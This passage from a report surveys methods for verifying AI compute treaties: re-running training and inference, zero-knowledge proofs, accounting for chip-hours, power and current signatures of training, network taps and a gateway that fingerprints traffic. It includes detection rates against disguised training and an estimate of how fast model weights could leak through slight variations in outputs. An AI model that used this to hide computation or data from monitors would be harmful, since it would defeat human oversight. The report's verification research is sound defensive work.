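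During inference, each answer passes through the same kind of blocks, so recomputing a block shows whether the declared model produced the answer. Jin and colleagues compare this method with an earlier tool, SVIP, which tests some of the model's internal values but only addresses cases where a cheaper model is substituted.

They calculated the chance of detecting several violations during fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Where two figures appear, the higher one is for smaller blocks.

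| Violation | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a quarter of the training steps | 5% | 87% |
| Replacing every layer at one step | 20% | 87% or 98% |
| Altering a tenth of the weights at one step | 50% | 50% or 75% |

Fine-tuning took 18 to 36 percent longer for this model and 11 to 28 percent longer for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The company also had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples for the Qwen model, which would be a serious burden in a run with billions of examples.

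The inference check could miss some deliberate changes when numbers were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, because ordinary rounding differences were large enough to hide them. These differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller with 32-bit numbers, which Jin and colleagues recommend as the minimum precision for checking inference. A treaty verifier would also start with less knowledge than the customer in Jin and colleagues' setup, who supplies the training data and has a trusted fingerprint of the original model.

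### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so the verifier would not need to handle secret files. The prover runs the workload and then computes a proof from it. The verifier checks the proof against the public commitments without repeating the work.

Such proofs differ in what they establish. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of inference, which show that a committed model produced an output from a given input, from proofs that each training step used the committed data and weights. Other proofs certify a property of training without covering every calculation. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, the prover reveals the model's architecture and its score on chosen test sequences, and proves that the secret weights achieve that score. This helps to show how well the model performs, but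 doesn't show which data it was trained on.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it takes longer, often involves randomness, and carries state from one step to the next. It also describes ZkAudit, in which a developer first proves that committed weights were trained on committed data. Auditors can then request proven answers to further questions about the weights or the data, much as a verifier would under the testing agreement.

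The proof systems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reviewed handled models with up to 13 billion weights. One of them, zkLLM, needs up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model of that size. Another, VeriLoRA, needs about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model, so proving a million steps one after another would take about eight years. Full training had been proved only for models with tens of millions of weights. These systems also replace the chips' rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

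Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only random samples of the original calculation. Before training, the prover commits to its training plan, data and starting weights. During the run, the chips fingerprint intermediate results at every step, and network records tie these fingerprints to real traffic. An auditor then picks a step and some of the numbers in it. The prover repeats the step and proves that those numbers match the fingerprints and follow from the declared operation. The sampling formula is the same as for segments, so if at least 1 percent of the numbers in a result are wrong, 4,605 random checks miss all of them with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

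The system would add an estimated 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight model, mostly to make the computation repeatable. A deployable proof of concept is estimated to take about 36 months. Nobody has yet built the system or measured these costs at that scale.

The proposal lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, which calculates the gradients, was done correctly. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has done this for a model with even a million weights. They presumably mean in the chips' own rounded arithmetic, since they cite larger examples in exact arithmetic. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The design also needs faster software that gives repeatable results and a reliable way to match network traffic to the calculations that produced it. It does not yet cover mixtures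 of experts, training across several data centres, or reinforcement learning. The proof of training data cannot handle reinforcement learning either.

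## Checking that the chips did no undeclared work

Re-execution can show that a declared run was genuine, but the same chips may also have trained or served a second large model that the prover did not declare. At known sites, the verifier can look for such work by accounting for the chips' time, measuring their electricity use, or recording the data that passes through the data centre.

### Compute accounting

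Compute accounting is harder without reliable workload certificates, because the verifier has to work out for itself how long the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues give this formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. It stays below 100 percent in practice, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Once re-execution has confirmed the run, the verifier can calculate the number of declared operations from the model's design and the amount of data. Electricity meters on the servers can show the total chip-hours used.

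Here is an invented example. A prover's 10,000 chips run for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. The prover declares 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work. If the verifier assumes 50 percent utilisation, the declaration explains

1.08 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) = 6.0 million chip-hours

This leaves 1.2 million chip-hours unexplained, a sixth of the total. If the verifier assumes 40 percent utilisation instead, the same declared work would account for 7.5 million chip-hours, which is more than the chips provided, so no chip-hours would be left unexplained.

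The result depends on utilisation, which the verifier can only estimate. If the true utilisation was 41.7 percent, the prover spent every chip-hour on declared work, but a verifier that assumed 50 percent would accuse it of hiding a sixth of its chip-hours. Assuming 40 percent avoids this false alarm, but if the prover actually reached 50 percent, the verifier would overlook about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work a month. At that rate, training the 500-billion-weight model from the earlier example would take about 17 months, though a smaller model could take much less time.

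Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate of utilisation, so that a prover cannot gain hidden capacity by running its declared work more efficiently than the verifier expected. To limit false alarms, the verifier could use the best utilisation that similar systems have achieved, and help an honest prover reach it. Utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software, and training commonly reaches about 50 percent.

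Training programs often compute an intermediate result twice because this can be faster than fetching a stored copy. The formula counts only the operations the model needs, so it leaves out this repeated work, which also takes chip time and energy.

### Estimating computation from electricity

Since every operation uses energy, a power meter offers a second estimate of the total. It does not read the model's weights or code. In simplified form,

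energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

where overhead includes the power an idle chip draws. The difficulty is that the energy per operation is not fixed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, and found that it varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data.

They then calculated an upper bound on the undeclared work that an energy reading could miss, as a fraction of what the chip could have done in the same time using the declared number format. The bound is 1.16, even if the verifier has confirmed the declared work and its format. It can exceed 1 because chips run faster in some formats than in others. In an experiment, they did extra work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. The true maximum therefore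 lies between 0.41 and 1.16, so energy readings alone are far too loose a check for a verifier to rely on.

Further knowledge narrows the range. Each row of this table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on undeclared work |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 |
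| Any hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second row requires knowing the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no deployable method can establish it. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. The third row assumes what a cheating prover would want to compute, which a verifier cannot confirm from the meter. Kimpson and colleagues also took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, but a verifier would need an external meter, whose readings would include power conversion losses and electricity for cooling. They have not extended the bound from one chip to a whole facility.

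Another approach is to test whether a chip has spare capacity. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes sending the chip puzzles that take a known amount of computation or memory and timing its answers. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy with something else. The paper calls these signals heuristic indicators and does not claim that they prove what a chip was doing.

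### Telling training from inference

A data centre's average power draw is weak evidence of what it is computing. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with computing capacity equal to 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and the size of that load does not distinguish it from other large electricity users. Changes in power draw over time are more informative. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Inference has no such rhythm, because users' requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work.

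*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter for the whole facility could pick up this rhythm. In simulations, the method identified at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Only one of eight disguises defeated it. The strongest version of that disguise hid up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. The power data came from a model of a data centre, so the method still needs to be tested on a real one. It also detects any load with a similar rhythm, even if the load isn't AI training.

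*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports measurements from a single NVIDIA H200. A probe on the chip's auxiliary power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a model, ran inference or stood idle. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating text) and used it to flag any five-second window that looked different. This method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows with prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways.

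Kimpson also ran the method as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. The test recordings contained short episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate may not hold for a working chip, because the chip tested was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for only 0.475 hours. The monitor raised no alarm during the text generation, but the test was so short that the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour across 10,000 chips. Somebody would have to investigate these alarms, because they show only that the current did not match the declared work, and ordinary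 scientific computing can trigger them.

The trained model ran on one chip and had 168 million weights, about 1/3,000 as many as the model in the earlier example. None of the disguises adapted to the detector, though a determined state's disguises might. The method also depends on a clean and complete reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of idle time, an obvious failure. Other faults in the reference made the monitor miss training without raising any false alarms. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording, spread it over several days, and regularly check that the monitor still reacts to known training.

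Two other studies fitted their detectors to examples of both training and permitted work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) also used an external current probe. Its detector distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on types of model it had not been fitted to. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reached 98 percent accuracy across nine types of GPU, the kind of chip most AI developers use. Its detector used readings taken once a second from nine of the chip's own counters, including power, temperature and memory use. This method is cheap and does not noticeably slow the chip, but the verifier has to trust counters inside hardware that the prover controls.

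Detection rates fell for some kinds of disguised training, to between 48 and 88 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's study and to 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their rate to at least 98 percent with a second test. Kimpson's recordings did not include the disguise that was hardest to detect in these studies, so the 99.9 percent figure does not show that Kimpson's method is better.

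### What the measurements reveal about the prover

Electrical measurements can still leak secrets. Power readings show when the prover is training and when its service is busy. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier research in which observers inferred a model's architecture and training settings from a GPU's magnetic field or memory traffic. A slow meter on a whole building should reveal much less than a probe that takes 200,000 readings a second from one chip, but it also gives the verifier less evidence.

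The prover therefore has reason to keep the raw readings under its control. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine the devices only on site and under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. The prover could also take apart a random sample of the devices to check for hidden functions. A trusted cluster could do any further analysis of the readings and release only a short result.

### Recording data with network taps

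Comparing network tap records with the declaration could show both that the declared work took place and that the chips did nothing else. Taps can also test a chip's memory by sending the chip enough data to fill most of it and checking that the chip can return the data.

Taps would be most informative on the links between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory. These links carry terabytes per second, and the hardware is often proprietary or sealed in the same package as the chip. Baker and colleagues expect that installing taps there would require redesigning the hardware. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to reach, but taps on them would not capture anything that happens inside a server.

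Storage is a problem in both places. Baker and colleagues estimate that each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds. Even at the slowest of those rates, 100 gigabytes per second, one tap would collect 8.6 petabytes a day. The taps therefore have to keep random samples or process data as it passes. If the traffic is encrypted, the records are of little use unless the prover later provides the keys in a protected setting. Nobody yet has a complete method for confirming from such records that a cluster ran only the declared code.

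### The Secure Gateway Device

Storing fingerprints of data takes much less space than storing the data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use fingerprints in the Secure Gateway Device, a design described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The device sits where a data centre connects to the outside world, so it handles far less traffic than taps between chips would. It is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving unnoticed, but it does not detect the work itself.

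Data would pass through the device as follows.

1. The device replaces the adjustable parts of each packet's address information and sends packets out on a fixed schedule, which leaves little room for hidden messages.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the packets' contents and sends only the fingerprint to the verifier. The prover keeps the contents.
3. Later, the verifier selects fingerprints at random. The prover brings the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that it fits the declared work.

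If the prover misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record, regardless of the total amount of traffic.

The device needs random numbers for the first step, and a party that chose them alone could use them to send messages. The prover and verifier therefore each commit to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. Each side supplies some of the processors and watches what the other side's processors send, using passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre into two copies. The prover can recompute every fingerprint and confirm that nothing else reaches the verifier, so neither side has to trust the other's processors.

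Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much, although companies already use specialised hardware that processes traffic at such speeds. The design would delay packets by an estimated 10 to 100 milliseconds, but no hardware test supports that estimate, and the researchers say the design still needs empirical validation. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

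The main remaining weakness is that the model's answers could carry out small amounts of hidden information. A verifier cannot rule this out because honest re-runs can differ slightly. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of about 40 megabits per second, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable inference would largely prevent this. The researchers note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has published software for repeatable inference on a commercial-scale model with apparently little loss of speed. The design also assumes that no other connection leaves the building, which guards, cameras and inspections would have to ensure.

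### Do both sides need to trust the AI chips?

Cankaya and colleagues see not needing processors that both sides trust as a major advantage. They cite a survey of chip manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The low-trust system hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes a similar approach. Such designs replace a very hard chip-security problem with the more familiar one of guarding a building, though each side still needs processors that it trusts itself.

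Baker and colleagues argue for using security features built into the chips, which can record directly which code and data a chip used. External devices have to infer this, which will always leave some uncertainty. They suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation. That tolerance may shrink, because developers need less and less computation to reach a given level of capability.

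The two positions can be combined, since Baker and colleagues also consider current chips too insecure to rely on and suggest that states could start with methods that are closer to ready and add on-chip features later. External devices are the better starting point between rival states because they can be fitted to existing chips. They would still be a large undertaking, since keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, and therefore millions of devices. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

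A few companies have begun to build the hardware. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. One firm in this field, Amodo, provided the H200 and current sensor for Kimpson's study. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of H200s. Amodo is also working on fingerprinting network traffic, analysing power use and wiping chips' memory. The start-up Lucid Computing is developing verification methods through experiments and real-world trials.

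### Auditing a company's own records

A company that accepts an outside auditor can keep much more detailed records of its computing than a power meter provides. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed such a scheme in November to verify a slowdown in AI research. Companies would shift computing power from work that makes models more capable to other uses, such as serving customers. In one illustration, the share of computing power used for capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent.

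The company would log the chip-hours, chip type and time of every workload, along with the person or account responsible. It would also record the code and datasets for research workloads, and the model and number of tokens for inference. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, estimate how much capacity stood idle, and have staff and AI sort the work into categories. Perhaps every two weeks, it would publish the share of computing power in each category, with an estimate of the error, and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from those it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure, and the public would not see the full logs.

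Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent despite those incentives. This figure is an estimate and does not come from a trial. If it refers to total computing power, 6 percent of the 7.2 million chip-hours in the invented example would equal 600 chips running all month.

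Dean and Larsen acknowledge that they cannot draw a sharp line between capability research and other research, so accurate hours would not settle every dispute. They want companies to publish the figures in financial disclosures or under regulations that punish false reports. A rival government would have less reason to trust those penalties.
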